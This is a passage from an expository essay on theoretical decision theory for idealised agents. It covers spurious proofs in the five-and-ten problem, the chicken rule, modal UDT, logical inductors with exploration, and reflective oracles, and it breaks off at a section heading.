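The harmful self-knowledge is therefore the agent's knowledge of the order in which it would find proofs if they existed. Without it, the agent's system could still reach line 6 but not line 7. An agent that can read its own source code will usually know this order, because the code sets it.

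### The first outcome on each list

Benson-Tilsen then works out how the order determines the choice. His agent has a list of possible outcomes for each action. It goes down each list, asking the oracle whether each outcome is provable for that action, and records the first one that is. It then takes the action with the highest recorded outcome, choosing the higher-numbered action in a tie.

For each action, the agent always records either the first outcome on the list or the true payoff. The true payoff is provable, so the agent never goes past it on the list. If the agent stops earlier, the system can prove two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore that the agent doesn't take that action. The system can then prove every payoff for the action, including the first on the list, so the agent must have stopped there.

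According to Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first outcome on each action's list. With two actions, the agent takes the worse one if the first outcome it tries for the better action is lower than both the true payoff of the worse action and the first outcome it tries for the worse action. Otherwise it takes the better one.

Suppose the agent tries 5 first as the payoff for "take the $5" and 0 first as the payoff for "take the $10". Assume it is provable that the agent doesn't take the $10. Any payoff for taking the $10 is then provable, so the agent records 0, the first one it tries. It records 5 for taking the $5, and since 0 is less than 5, it doesn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable without the assumption that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent does record 0 for the $10 and takes the $5.

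Now suppose the agent tries 0 first for both actions and "take the $10" has the higher number. This time it takes the $10. To see why, assume it takes the $5. Then it must have recorded 0 for the $10, and the system can prove that it did. The system can then prove that if the agent provably doesn't take the $5, it records 0 for the $5 too, and the tie goes to the $10. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the agent doesn't take the $5, which contradicts the assumption.

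The same rule covers other starting points:

| Tried first for "take the $5" | Tried first for "take the $10" | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the $5 |
| 10 | 0 | the $5 |
| 0 | 0 | the $10, if it wins ties |
| 0 | 5 | the $10 |
| 5 | 10 | the $10 |

Starting every list at 0 isn't an obvious mistake, but whether the agent takes the larger bill then depends on how the programmer numbered the actions. The loss also has no limit. In the first row, the agent would still take the $5 if the other bill were worth a million dollars.

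### Other ways to reach a spurious proof

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that seems safer because it takes the $10 by default. It takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more. Yet if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes P true. So by Löb's theorem, P is provable.

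The default puts the $10 at a disadvantage, because finding a proof can only move the agent towards the $5. A more even-handed agent would search for any proof of what the two actions pay, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one it finds. In the simple problem, this agent takes the $10 because the straightforward proof is very short.

This works only if the straightforward proof is short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* considers a universe that performs a long calculation before it pays the 10. The straightforward proof has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it concerns a branch that the agent never enters. The post adds that if the calculation ended in a payoff of 0, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof. A good choice in one problem is therefore weak evidence that an agent is comparing its options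 properly.

In the post's main example, an agent accepts proofs from outside and takes any action that a valid proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier looks for a proof that the action worth $5 is best. If one exists, the supplier will hand it over and the agent will obey, so it will never take the other action, which is really worth $10. The proof's conclusion would then be true, so by Löb's theorem the proof does exist. The agent loses $5 even though it accepts only valid proofs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that for an agent that obeys such proofs, it makes no difference whether an adversary supplies one or the agent thinks of it.

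An odd set of axioms can have the same effect even if the agent knows nothing about its search order. Vladimir_Nesov imagines an agent in Newcomb's problem whose list of theorems begins with "if I take one box, I get nothing" and "if I take both, I get $1,000". The agent takes both boxes, which makes both statements true. An agent that knows its search order can fail this way with ordinary axioms, even if nobody planted the bad theorem.

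### Having the information, deriving the action and using it

"Knowing its own action" can mean that an agent has the information that determines its action, that it derives the action before it has finished deciding, or that it uses that derivation to decide. Only using the derivation makes the agent choose badly, and only if the agent uses it to judge what the other actions are worth.

Every agent in these examples has the information, because it has its own code. Vladimir_Nesov notes that such an agent's action is always provable, so at best the agent won't find the proof before it decides. This needn't cause trouble. *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, an earlier version of the model, gives the agent perfect knowledge of itself and as much computing time as it wants. The agent searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the highest payoff it finds for each action,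 rather than the first.

If this agent could prove early that it won't take some action, it could then prove that the action has an enormous payoff. It would therefore take the action, and its formal system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, the agent can't find such a proof in time to affect its choice. The agent has all the facts that determine its action, but it still compares the options correctly.

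An agent could also derive its action early without harm. Benson-Tilsen mentions that a proof-searching agent could ask how much any program would receive for taking the $5 and how much any program would receive for taking the $10. The answers are $5 and $10, whatever this particular agent does. If the agent proved halfway through the comparison that it would take the $10, it could still finish and get the same result.

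The agent in the nine-line derivation does use what its system can prove about its action when it chooses, but indirectly. It asks the oracle whether taking the $10 pays 0, never whether it will take the $5. Whether the $10 pays 0 seems to be a question about the world, but the answer is yes only because the system can prove that the agent won't take the $10.

People also make strange predictions about actions they won't take. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski imagines someone who knows he will take the $10 and thinks he would have to be blind to take the $5. This absurd thought does no harm, because he takes the better bill anyway. But the formal agent can know that it will take the $5, and its absurd prediction about the $10 then keeps it from taking the better bill. A commenter suggested that an agent should examine its algorithm, see what it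 does and stop there. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the examination is pointless unless the agent will use the result, and that nothing compels an agent to act as it has concluded it will.

### Is it just the wrong kind of "if"?

In a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, one reader blames the problem on using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if". The reader thinks the method works remarkably well for a shortcut and that its limits are unsurprising. The reader is right about the error. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true as a logical conditional, but it doesn't tell the agent what it would get by taking the $10.

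But the logical "if" lets the agent in Newcomb's problem discover that its choice also settles what the predictor does. Asking what payoff the universe gives an arbitrary program yields the right answers in simple cases, but Benson-Tilsen is interested in agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. These agents need to reason about what follows from their own action, and the same kind of reasoning leads them to the spurious proofs.

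One proposal in the discussion of Slepnev's model was to keep the logical "if" but filter out spurious statements, by rejecting a conditional if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that its antecedent is false. One reply was that somebody could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent choosing between two actions. Action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10. Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would yield 10. But proving this would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't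 prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The agent therefore takes action 2.

Peano arithmetic also proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing. The agent would take action 1 only if Peano arithmetic had in effect proved its own consistency, and in that case it would be inconsistent and the payoff would be 0. This conditional seems as spurious as the one about the $10 bill, yet Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't take action 1. So keeping an agent from proving what it will do doesn't guarantee that all of its conditionals are sensible. (Agents that use probabilities face a version of the same problem, according to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.)

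Chris_Leong asked why an agent couldn't ignore what it knows about its own choice. One difficulty is that knowledge about something else can have the same effect. In Garrabrant's example, the agent and a twin with the same code each choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose the agent discards any proof about its own action. It can still prove that the twin will make the same choice, which makes the $10 worth taking. But if it can also prove that the twin takes the $5, it can prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. Garrabrant assumes that the agent takes the $5 when its valuations conflict. So if it is provable that both take the $5, both do, and by Löb's theorem it is again provable that they do.

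The commenter whose design Garrabrant was criticising replied that each twin would have its own tiny chance of acting differently, so neither could prove that they would match. This may work for agents with independent sources of randomness, but it doesn't help two deterministic twins.

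## How can a reasoning agent avoid foreseeing its own action?

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $5 because its formal system can prove something about what the agent will do. Hiding the agent's code from it would prevent this, but the agent needs the code to recognise copies of itself in problems such as Newcomb's. Another remedy lets the agent keep all its information and adds a clause that would make the conclusion of any proof about its action false.

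### The chicken rule

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has such a clause, which comes before its comparison of payoffs:

1. For each action, the agent asks the oracle whether the formal system proves that the agent does not take it. If the answer is yes, the agent takes that action immediately.
2. If every answer is no, the agent compares the provable payoffs as before.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The agent is committed to a crash in the sense that if the proof system ever proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes it, and the system has then proved a falsehood. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov says that he arrived at the rule in April 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". An action implies absurdity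 when the assumption that the agent takes it leads to a contradiction, which is the same as a proof that the agent doesn't take it.

The chicken rule stops the derivation that led the agent to the $5. That derivation depended on applying Löb's theorem to the line "if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then it takes the $5". Under the rule, this line no longer follows, because a proof that the agent takes the $5 is also a proof that it doesn't take the $10, and step 1 would then make a consistent agent take the $10.

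### Why the agent takes one box

Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent takes only box B in Newcomb's problem. The first is that the system proves the right payoff for each action using only the code of the universe.

The second lemma is that the system proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that taking only box B pays $42. Since the payoff can't be both $42 and $1,000,000, the system could then prove that the agent doesn't take only box B. Step 1 would then make the agent take only box B, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system, one that proves only true statements, can't do that. So the agent finds a single, correct payoff for each action and takes only box B, which pays $1,000,000.

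Step 1 never runs in this argument, and it never will if the system is sound. It still matters because it is part of the code, which the system has to take into account. Without step 1, a proof of the $42 payoff need not involve anything false, because the agent might take both boxes, which would make the statement about box B trivially true.

A reader of the post asked why this agent is needed when a program that always takes only box B would do just as well. Slepnev replied that his agent works for many different universes. The proof carries over, for example, to the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agent fails if it can't prove a payoff for every action. Slepnev says this often happens in games between non-identical players, and that he has no good solution for those games.

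### How far the system must be trustworthy

Slepnev originally wrote that the $42 proof would make the system inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make the system unsound. An inconsistent system proves some statement and its negation, while an unsound one proves something false. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to it produces a system that is consistent but unsound.

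The comments also explain how much soundness the argument needs when there are two actions. Consistency is enough for the action that the agent checks first. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take this action, the agent would take it, and the system could verify this by checking its own proof. The system would then have proved both that the agent takes the action and that it doesn't.

The second action requires a slightly stronger assumption. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take this action, the agent would take it unless the first check had already succeeded. The system could therefore prove that the first check succeeded and, by the argument just given, that the system is inconsistent. So it is enough that the system is consistent and doesn't prove its own inconsistency. Mathematicians are about as confident that this holds for Peano arithmetic as they are of anything.

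But Peano arithmetic can't prove the second lemma. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if Peano arithmetic proved that it can't prove some statement, it would also prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem. The proof that the agent takes one box therefore needs a stronger system, such as the standard axioms of set theory.

The chicken rule makes the agent's action unpredictable to its own formal system but not to other people. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic can follow the two lemmas and predict in a minute that the agent will take one box, although the agent's system can't prove this with a proof of any length. Slepnev didn't design the rule to protect an agent from outside predictors.

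The system can still prove what follows from each action. According to Vladimir_Nesov, diagonal steps aim to make an event unpredictable unconditionally but predictable on the assumption that the agent acts in a certain way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent should be unable to prove "I cooperate" but able to prove "if I cooperate, so does the other player", because without the second proof it would have no reason to cooperate.

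### A version without an oracle

No computer can answer every question about what is provable, so the agent with an oracle is imaginary. An ordinary program can only avoid finding a proof of its action before it decides. Vladimir_Nesov therefore limits the diagonal step to a fixed period:

1. Take the useful proofs, which in Newcomb's problem are the two that derive the right payoffs from the code of the universe. Let L be the length of the longer one.
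2. Have the agent go through all proofs in order of length. Let N be the number of steps it needs to cover every proof up to length L. By then it has both useful proofs and can decide.
3. Before it decides, have the agent run this search for N steps and act against any prediction of its own action that turns up.

If the system is sound, the agent finds no such prediction in those N steps. Spurious counterfactuals are still possible, because the agent could find a short proof that taking only box B pays nothing, even though the shortest proof that it won't take only box B is too long to find in those N steps.

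The remedy is for the agent to spend a longer period of M steps looking for proofs that it won't take an action, and to take that action if it finds one. Suppose that L is 1,000 symbols and the agent finds a proof of the spurious payoff within that limit. The useful proof shows that taking only box B pays $1,000,000, which contradicts the spurious payoff. Joining the two proofs and adding a few lines therefore proves that the agent doesn't take only box B, in a little over 2,000 symbols. If M is large enough to cover proofs of that length, the agent would find this one and take only box B, and the system would again have proved a falsehood. So a sound system has no proof of the spurious payoff within the first 1,000 symbols, and the agent decides using the right payoffs.

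The programmer has to know L in advance, which the version with the oracle doesn't require. The guard also requires much more computation. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so a simple search that has to cover strings of 2,100 symbols instead of 1,000 checks more than the square of the original number of strings.

In the comments, endoself objected that N is part of the agent's code and can therefore affect the length of proofs about the agent. Raising N might raise L, which would require a higher N again. Vladimir_Nesov agreed that this could happen, though it doesn't in his example because the useful proofs don't involve the agent's internals. He replied that, in general, the programmer needs an L that remains an upper bound even after the guard is extended to cover twice that length.

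Whether such a bound exists depends on how the proofs use N. If they only mention it, it adds little to their length, since even 10 to the power of 3,000 takes few symbols to write. If they have to trace the guarded search step by step, L could grow as fast as the guard does. That could easily happen when an agent faces another agent like itself and has to prove how the other will behave.

### Is it the only way to win?

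Benson-Tilsen shows that the order of an agent's search can replace the chicken rule. Suppose that his agent tries possible payoffs for each action in order, starting with ∞, which is higher than any payoff it could receive. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action pays ∞. The agent would record ∞ and take that action, or another action also recorded as ∞. It would not receive ∞, so the system would have proved a falsehood. This never happens if the system is sound, and the agent records the true payoffs.

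If an agent finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, it won't take the $10, so the statement it proved is vacuously true. But if it finds a proof that taking the $10 pays a fortune, it will take the $10 and receive only $10, which makes the statement false. An agent that checks the highest payoffs first could therefore only be misled by proofs that overstate a payoff, and a sound system contains no such proofs.

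Benson-Tilsen then proves that if the programmer knows the actions and the possible payoffs, but not which payoff belongs to which action, every list has to start with ∞ or the highest possible payoff. Any other choice fails for some assignment of payoffs.

Suppose payoffs can range from 0 to 100, and the programmer starts the list for action X at 50 and the list for action Y at 60. In fact, X pays 100 and Y pays 55. The first entry for X is lower than both the true payoff of Y and the first entry for Y, so by Benson-Tilsen's theorem about search order, the agent takes Y and gets 55 instead of 100.

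Benson-Tilsen says this result shows that playing chicken is "the only way to win", but it covers a narrow class of agents. They all have an oracle, know their universe completely and differ only in the order of their lists. The payoff for an action must also be the same whoever takes it and for whatever reason. The corollary doesn't rule out an agent with another design, such as one that considers what any program would receive for taking the $10. It also explains why the earlier agent that searched up to a length limit and kept the highest payoff it found was safe without a chicken rule. Keeping the highest payoff has the same effect as trying the highest first.

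### Decision rules that need no clause

Later versions of the agent use provability logic, which treats "it is provable that" as a basic operator and has Löb's theorem as an axiom. A computer can decide whether any formula of this logic is a theorem, so the agent doesn't need an oracle. One such agent, modal UDT, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in that order, it checks each action in turn for a proof that taking it leads to that outcome. It takes the first action that has such a proof, or a default action if none does.

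In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first asks whether taking the $5 provably pays $10. The system could prove that only if it also proved that the agent doesn't take the $5. But the agent would then take the $5 at once, making the second proof's conclusion false, so in a sound system the answer is no. Next the agent asks whether taking the $10 provably pays $10, finds that it does and takes it, so it never asks whether taking the $10 provably pays nothing.

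This procedure commits the agent to acting against certain proofs about itself, even though it has no chicken rule. If the system proved that the agent would not take an action, the agent would find a proof that this action leads to the best outcome, and would act on it unless it found another such proof first. As in Benson-Tilsen's lists, the programmer has built the commitment into the order of the search instead of a separate clause.

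The threat works only if the program that does the search also takes the action. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure also starts with the best payoff, but when it evaluates the program that always outputs "Low", it may still recommend "Medium". The program being evaluated ignores that recommendation, so the spurious proof that "Medium" yields 3 never becomes false.

Provability logic requires the programmer to describe the whole decision problem in formulas about which actions the agent takes and what is provable. This suits puzzles about agents that read each other's code, but it is hard to see how anyone could describe a kitchen or a stock market that way.

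### Proofs that go through something else

The chicken rule concerns only statements about the agent's action. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious counterfactuals can also arise from statements about things correlated with the action. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and never pictures a number it isn't about to choose. Brain scans show that it will choose 5. From the scans, we could probably prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. We could also prove that if it chooses 10, it pictures 10. So if it chooses 10, it pictures both numbers, which is a contradiction, and from a contradiction we can prove any payoff for choosing 10. The post makes the same argument with a perfect predictor's forecast in place of the mental picture.

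This doesn't work against Slepnev's agent. If the system proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, then it also proves that the agent doesn't choose 10. The oracle reports whatever is provable, even if nobody has written it down. Step 1 would then make the agent choose 10, so a sound system can't have proved that the agent pictures only 5. Vladimir_Nesov's finite version handles the example in the same way, because his argument combines a spurious payoff with the true one and doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at the spurious one.

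The scans may well show an onlooker what the agent will choose, but the onlooker's conclusion can't be a theorem of the agent's own system. If someone added the scan results to that system as axioms, the agent would choose 10 and the axioms would be false. The objection does apply to an agent that checks only whether it has already written down a prediction of its own action, and not whether one follows from its other beliefs.

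More generally, the post calls the rule a hack because it prevents one contradiction without defining what it means to suppose that the agent acts differently. This criticism seems right, and the missing definition matters in some decision problems.

### What the agent supposes when it supposes another action

In one version of the five-and-ten problem, taking the $5 always pays 5, and taking the $10 pays 10 unless there is a proof that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays nothing. The chicken rule guarantees that no such proof exists, so an agent with the rule would receive 10 if it took the $10, but it takes the $5.

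Let Q be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, then it is provable that it doesn't". Suppose Q is provable. Then it is also provable that taking the $10 pays nothing. If the agent got past step 1, it would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. It could therefore take the $10 only because of step 1, which requires a proof that it doesn't, so Q is true. This shows that if Q is provable, then Q is true, so by Löb's theorem Q is provable. The agent concludes that the $10 is worthless and leaves it.

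In the modified problem, the system can prove that the agent takes the $10 only if the chicken rule fires. The payoff depends on whether the rule fired, so the agent evaluates the $10 in the one situation where it is worth nothing. In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, the system can likewise prove that the agent takes the $5 only if the rule fires, but this does no harm because the $5 is worth the same whatever the agent's reason for taking it. Modal UDT with Peano arithmetic makes the same mistake in the modified problem, although it has no explicit chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen's corollary doesn't cover such problems because it assumes that payoffs depend only on the action.

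Step 1 can also prevent two agents from cooperating if they check their actions in different orders. The order doesn't matter for a single agent, as a reply in the comments on Slepnev's post explains, because more than one check can succeed only if the system is unsound. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the same code, except that one checks "cooperate" first and the other checks "betray" first. If the system were inconsistent, every check would succeed, so the first agent would cooperate and the second would betray it. The system can't rule this out, because it can't prove its own consistency. The first agent therefore can't prove that if it cooperates, the other will too, and the two may fail to cooperate because of a difference in code that never affects what either does in step 1.

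### The price of the threat

Benson-Tilsen's corollary supports the rule, but he finds it unsatisfactory that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge on purpose. The loss is fairly specific, since the agent can still prove what each action would lead to. But it can't use its system to plan around its own future choices, the way someone who knows she will be late can ask a friend to order for her.

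He also doubts that an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The agent can't prove in its system that the rule never fires, so as far as it can tell, the rule might one day make it take a terrible action without considering the payoff. That gives the agent some reason to delete the rule, but doing so would expose it to the spurious proofs again. Benson-Tilsen leaves the question open.

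The danger is real if the system is unsound. Suppose an engineer wants a machine never to open a certain valve, and adds the axiom "this machine does not open the valve" to its system. A machine with the chicken rule finds a one-line proof that it doesn't open the valve, and so opens it. The engineer's mistake was to state as fact what the machine was supposed to choose. The engineer could safely have added an axiom describing the damage that opening the valve would cause, which the machine would then have weighed in its choice.

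An agent that uses the rule therefore stays uncertain of its action until it has decided, but only if its axioms are true, which it can't prove. Agents that reason with probabilities can use exploration for the same purpose, but they then actually take the bad action occasionally.

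## What goes wrong when an agent assigns probabilities to its own action?

In real decisions, agents can rarely prove what payoff each option would give, so most have to work with probabilities. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) calculates the expected payoff of each action, given that it takes that action. If it also assigns probabilities to its own actions, it can go wrong in much the same way as the proof-searching agent that took the $5.

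### Conditioning on an action that never happens

The expected payoff given an action is the average payoff across the cases in which the agent takes it. To calculate it, the agent multiplies the payoff in each case by the probability of that case, adds up the results, and divides by the probability of the action. If the agent assigns the action a probability of zero, this means dividing by zero, so the expected payoff is undefined.

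Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Eve, an EDT agent who must choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. Her expected payoff for taking the $100 is undefined, so she takes the $1, as she predicted. For the same reason, they add an exception to the usual claim that EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, which is that an agent already certain that it will take both boxes does so. They credit Spohn (1977) with the general point that extreme enough beliefs about her own choice can make Eve do anything, whatever she knows about the world.

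The standard reply is that nobody should be completely certain of what they will do, since a cosmic ray might strike Eve's brain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case in which a ray, if it strikes, makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. The chance of a ray is one in a billion, and Eve is otherwise sure that she will choose the $1. She reasons that if she takes the $100, a ray must have struck her and she will lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1. If she had been equally sure of choosing the $100, she would have taken the $1 as the sign of a ray and chosen the $100, so either belief is self-fulfilling.

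A different kind of doubt would solve her problem. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a million that she will choose the $100 on its merits. That is a thousand times as likely as a ray, so taking the $100 would almost certainly mean she had chosen it on its merits, and she would expect about $99. An agent's estimate for an improbable action therefore depends heavily on why it would take that action.

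### A market in mathematical statements

An agent that is a known program can get probabilities like Eve's from a logical inductor, an algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues that works like a market. Each mathematical statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are programs that use quick calculations to decide what to buy and sell. Every day the inductor receives some newly proved statements and sets new prices.

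The inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept charging 20 cents for contracts that pay out if some distant digit of π is a 7, a trader could keep selling them at a profit. The inductor therefore has to lower the price to about 10 cents, unless some quick program can predict the digits better.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about what a program will return, even if that program uses the inductor's probabilities to make its choice. An agent with a logical inductor therefore has a probability for its own action. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists well-calibrated predictions about other programs among the strengths of logical inductors, but notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a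 reasoner needs for a particular task.

### The trader who never loses

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) says that it doesn't work for such an agent to take the action with the highest expected payoff at the inductor's prices, though this seems natural. The paper credits Scott Garrabrant with pointing out the reason in 2017.

In Garrabrant's example, the agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day. Taking the $5 has a payoff of 0.5, and taking the $10 has a payoff of 1. The agent takes the $5 if the $5 has the higher expected payoff, and otherwise takes the $10. Traders influence these expected payoffs through conditional bets. For example, a trader can bet that if the agent takes the $10, the payoff will be close to 0. If the agent takes the $5, the bet is void and the trader gets its stake back.

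Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that taking the $5 yields 0.5 and that taking the $10 yields almost nothing, and nobody else has enough money to move the prices back. The agent looks at the prices and takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its first bet was accurate and its second is void. It can therefore repeat the bets every day, and the agent takes the $5 forever. The inductor still meets its guarantee, because no trader is making unlimited profits.

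This mispricing is a kind of spurious counterfactual. Garrabrant showed only that some logical inductors behave like this, and his construction needs a trader with a large head start. In the simple version, an inductor will price the $10 correctly if it immediately gives every proved statement a probability of 1 and keeps its prices consistent with elementary logic, because the payoff of the $10 is easy to prove. But agents need probabilities mainly when they have no such proof.

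Another idea is to keep the probability that the agent assigns to taking the $10 above some minimum. That wouldn't help by itself, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, so the agent also has to take it sometimes.

### Exploration

Exploration means taking each action now and then regardless of its estimated value. The agent can explore at random, or it can take an action whenever the inductor's probability for that action is below a small threshold ε. *Troll Bridge*, a post by Abram Demski, connects both methods to the chicken rule in a series of small steps. An agent with the chicken rule takes an action if it proves that it won't. The next agent takes an action if the action's probability is zero, the third does so if the probability is below ε, and the last takes the action at random with probability ε.

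Suppose ε is 1%. If the price of "the agent takes the $5" falls below 1 cent, the agent takes the $5, and anyone who bought the contract makes a large profit. If the price stays above 1 cent and the agent prefers the $10, the sellers profit. The price therefore stays near 1 cent, and the agent takes the $5 on about one day in a hundred, but no quick program can predict which days.

The same rule makes the agent sometimes take the $10 even if the rich trader has made it look worthless. On those days the trader's bets about the $10 are settled, and the trader loses money. Eventually the trader can't hold the price down, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but about 1% of days.

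Exploration can be dangerous because a single exploratory act could be fatal. If the agent explores on one decision in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of exploring at least once in its first thousand decisions.

Shrinking ε to zero over time, as a way to reduce this danger, fails for any schedule that is quick to compute, even one as gradual as 1/n on day n. The traders can concentrate on a few days that are very far apart. On those days, a rich trader makes one action look worthless, and a second trader keeps the probability of that action just above ε, so the agent never explores then. The second trader loses its bet every time, but ε is so small on those days that its total losses stay small. An agent can still explore on a shrinking share of days, provided that it explores infinitely often within every series of days that a quick program can pick out.

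### When the payoff depends on the prediction

Garrabrant's other example changes the payoff to

U = (A + 100 · P(A = 5)) / 1000

where A is the amount the agent takes, and P(A = 5) is the inductor's probability that day that the agent takes the $5. The agent gets a little more for taking the $10, but much more if the inductor expects it to take the $5.

| | Inductor is nearly sure of the $10 | Inductor is nearly sure of the $5 |
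|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the $10 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| Agent takes the $5 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the same information as the agent. The inductor learns the agent's habits, so an agent that almost always takes the $10 gets about 0.010 a day, and one that almost always takes the $5 gets about 0.105. The exploring agent settles on the $10 and earns about a tenth of what it could by almost always taking the $5.

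It does so because its exploration gives it misleading evidence. Suppose the agent usually takes the $10. Occasionally it explores and takes the $5, but the inductor didn't predict this, so P(A = 5) is as low as usual. The agent gets 0.005 instead of 0.010 and concludes that the $5 is worse. If it usually took the $5, an exploratory $10 would raise its payoff from 0.105 to 0.110, and it would start to switch. As it switched, the inductor would lower P(A = 5) and the payoff would fall to 0.010, even though the $10 would look slightly better at every point.

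An agent can therefore take the same action for two reasons, because it judges the action best or because it is exploring, and one may be more predictable than the other. The agent is trying to estimate what it would get if it made a habit of taking the $5, but its data show what it gets when it takes the $5 unexpectedly.

Exploration works like a clinical trial in which a coin toss decides who receives the drug. The coin toss breaks any link between the patients' health and their treatment, so doctors can see what the drug does. Exploration breaks the link between the agent's action and the prediction, so it measures the effect of the action with the prediction held fixed, which is the quantity a causal decision theorist would use. An EDT agent that learns from exploration can therefore end up taking both boxes.

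The agent can also learn to betray a partner. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a player of similar power that tries to imitate it, and both begin by cooperating. When the agent betrays the other player to explore, the other player doesn't foresee it and cooperates, so the agent profits and learns to betray. The other player gradually learns to expect this and betrays as well, but to the agent, the other player's betrayal looks unrelated to its own choices.

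The problem disappears if the predictor is strong enough to foresee the exploratory acts. It then expects the agent to take the $5 on exactly the days when the agent explores by doing so. The agent sees a high payoff on those days and learns to take the $5. Exploration therefore keeps the agent uncertain of its own action, which it needs in order to have evidence, but also makes it unpredictable to anyone no more powerful than itself, and in this problem that unpredictability loses it the money.

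### Testing whole strategies

Garrabrant's example gives some support to the earlier complaint that built-in randomness is blind, since the agent is misled because its exploratory acts don't come from its usual way of choosing. But the complaint doesn't include a replacement for exploration.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes one candidate, which learns from models of its situation without exploring. The agent has a finite list of models, each of which predicts the payoff of any given strategy. It first discards models that predict the wrong payoff for what it actually does. Then it picks the remaining model that predicts the highest payoff and follows the best strategy according to that model. If the prediction turns out to be false, the agent is less likely to keep the model next time.

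Suppose a weak predictor pays a million dollars if it expects the agent to take action 1, and the agent can always collect a little extra by taking action 2. The usual exploring agent learns to take action 2, since the predictor can't foresee its exploration. The new agent puts "always take action 1" into its model, both as its own strategy and as the strategy the predictor tries to foresee. In the model, this strategy earns a million dollars. If the agent learns to use this model, it takes action 1.

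Optimism could ruin an agent that has an infinite list of models. The agent might keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because there would always be another model in which the next press starts an endless series of rewards.

The agent can also do badly against a predictor that puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take. Suppose one of the boxes is itself worth $10. The agent switches between the boxes, never gets the $1,000, and averages about $5 a round. It later calculates that always taking one particular box would have earned it about $500 a round. This is correct, because the predictor placed the money according to the agent's actual choices, not that fixed strategy. The post does not settle whether the method does as well as it should even when problems of this kind are excluded.

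### Reflective oracles

An agent can also have consistent beliefs about its own action without exploring if it has a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program returns 1 greater than one half?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above one half and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random.

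Random answers let the oracle handle a diagonal step, in which a program queries the oracle about whether it will probably return 1, then returns 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never return 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always return 1, so the oracle would be wrong in both cases. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle can then answer at random. A reflective oracle randomises only where a definite answer isn't required, whereas an agent can explore whatever the odds.

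But consistency doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose two players must each choose left or right without communicating. Each gets 1 if both choose left, 10 if both choose right, and nothing if they choose differently. Each player uses a reflective oracle to predict the other and chooses the best response. One oracle predicts that both choose right, which makes right the best choice. Another predicts that both choose left, and is just as accurate. A third has each player choose right with probability 1/11, which makes the two options equally good and gives each player an average of about 0.9, less than they would get by both choosing left.

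The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't pick out the oracle that gives the best outcome, so someone would have to choose it. Eve has the same problem with the $1 and the $100. Several beliefs about what the agents will do would be self-fulfilling, and some of them lead to bad outcomes.

### The troll bridge

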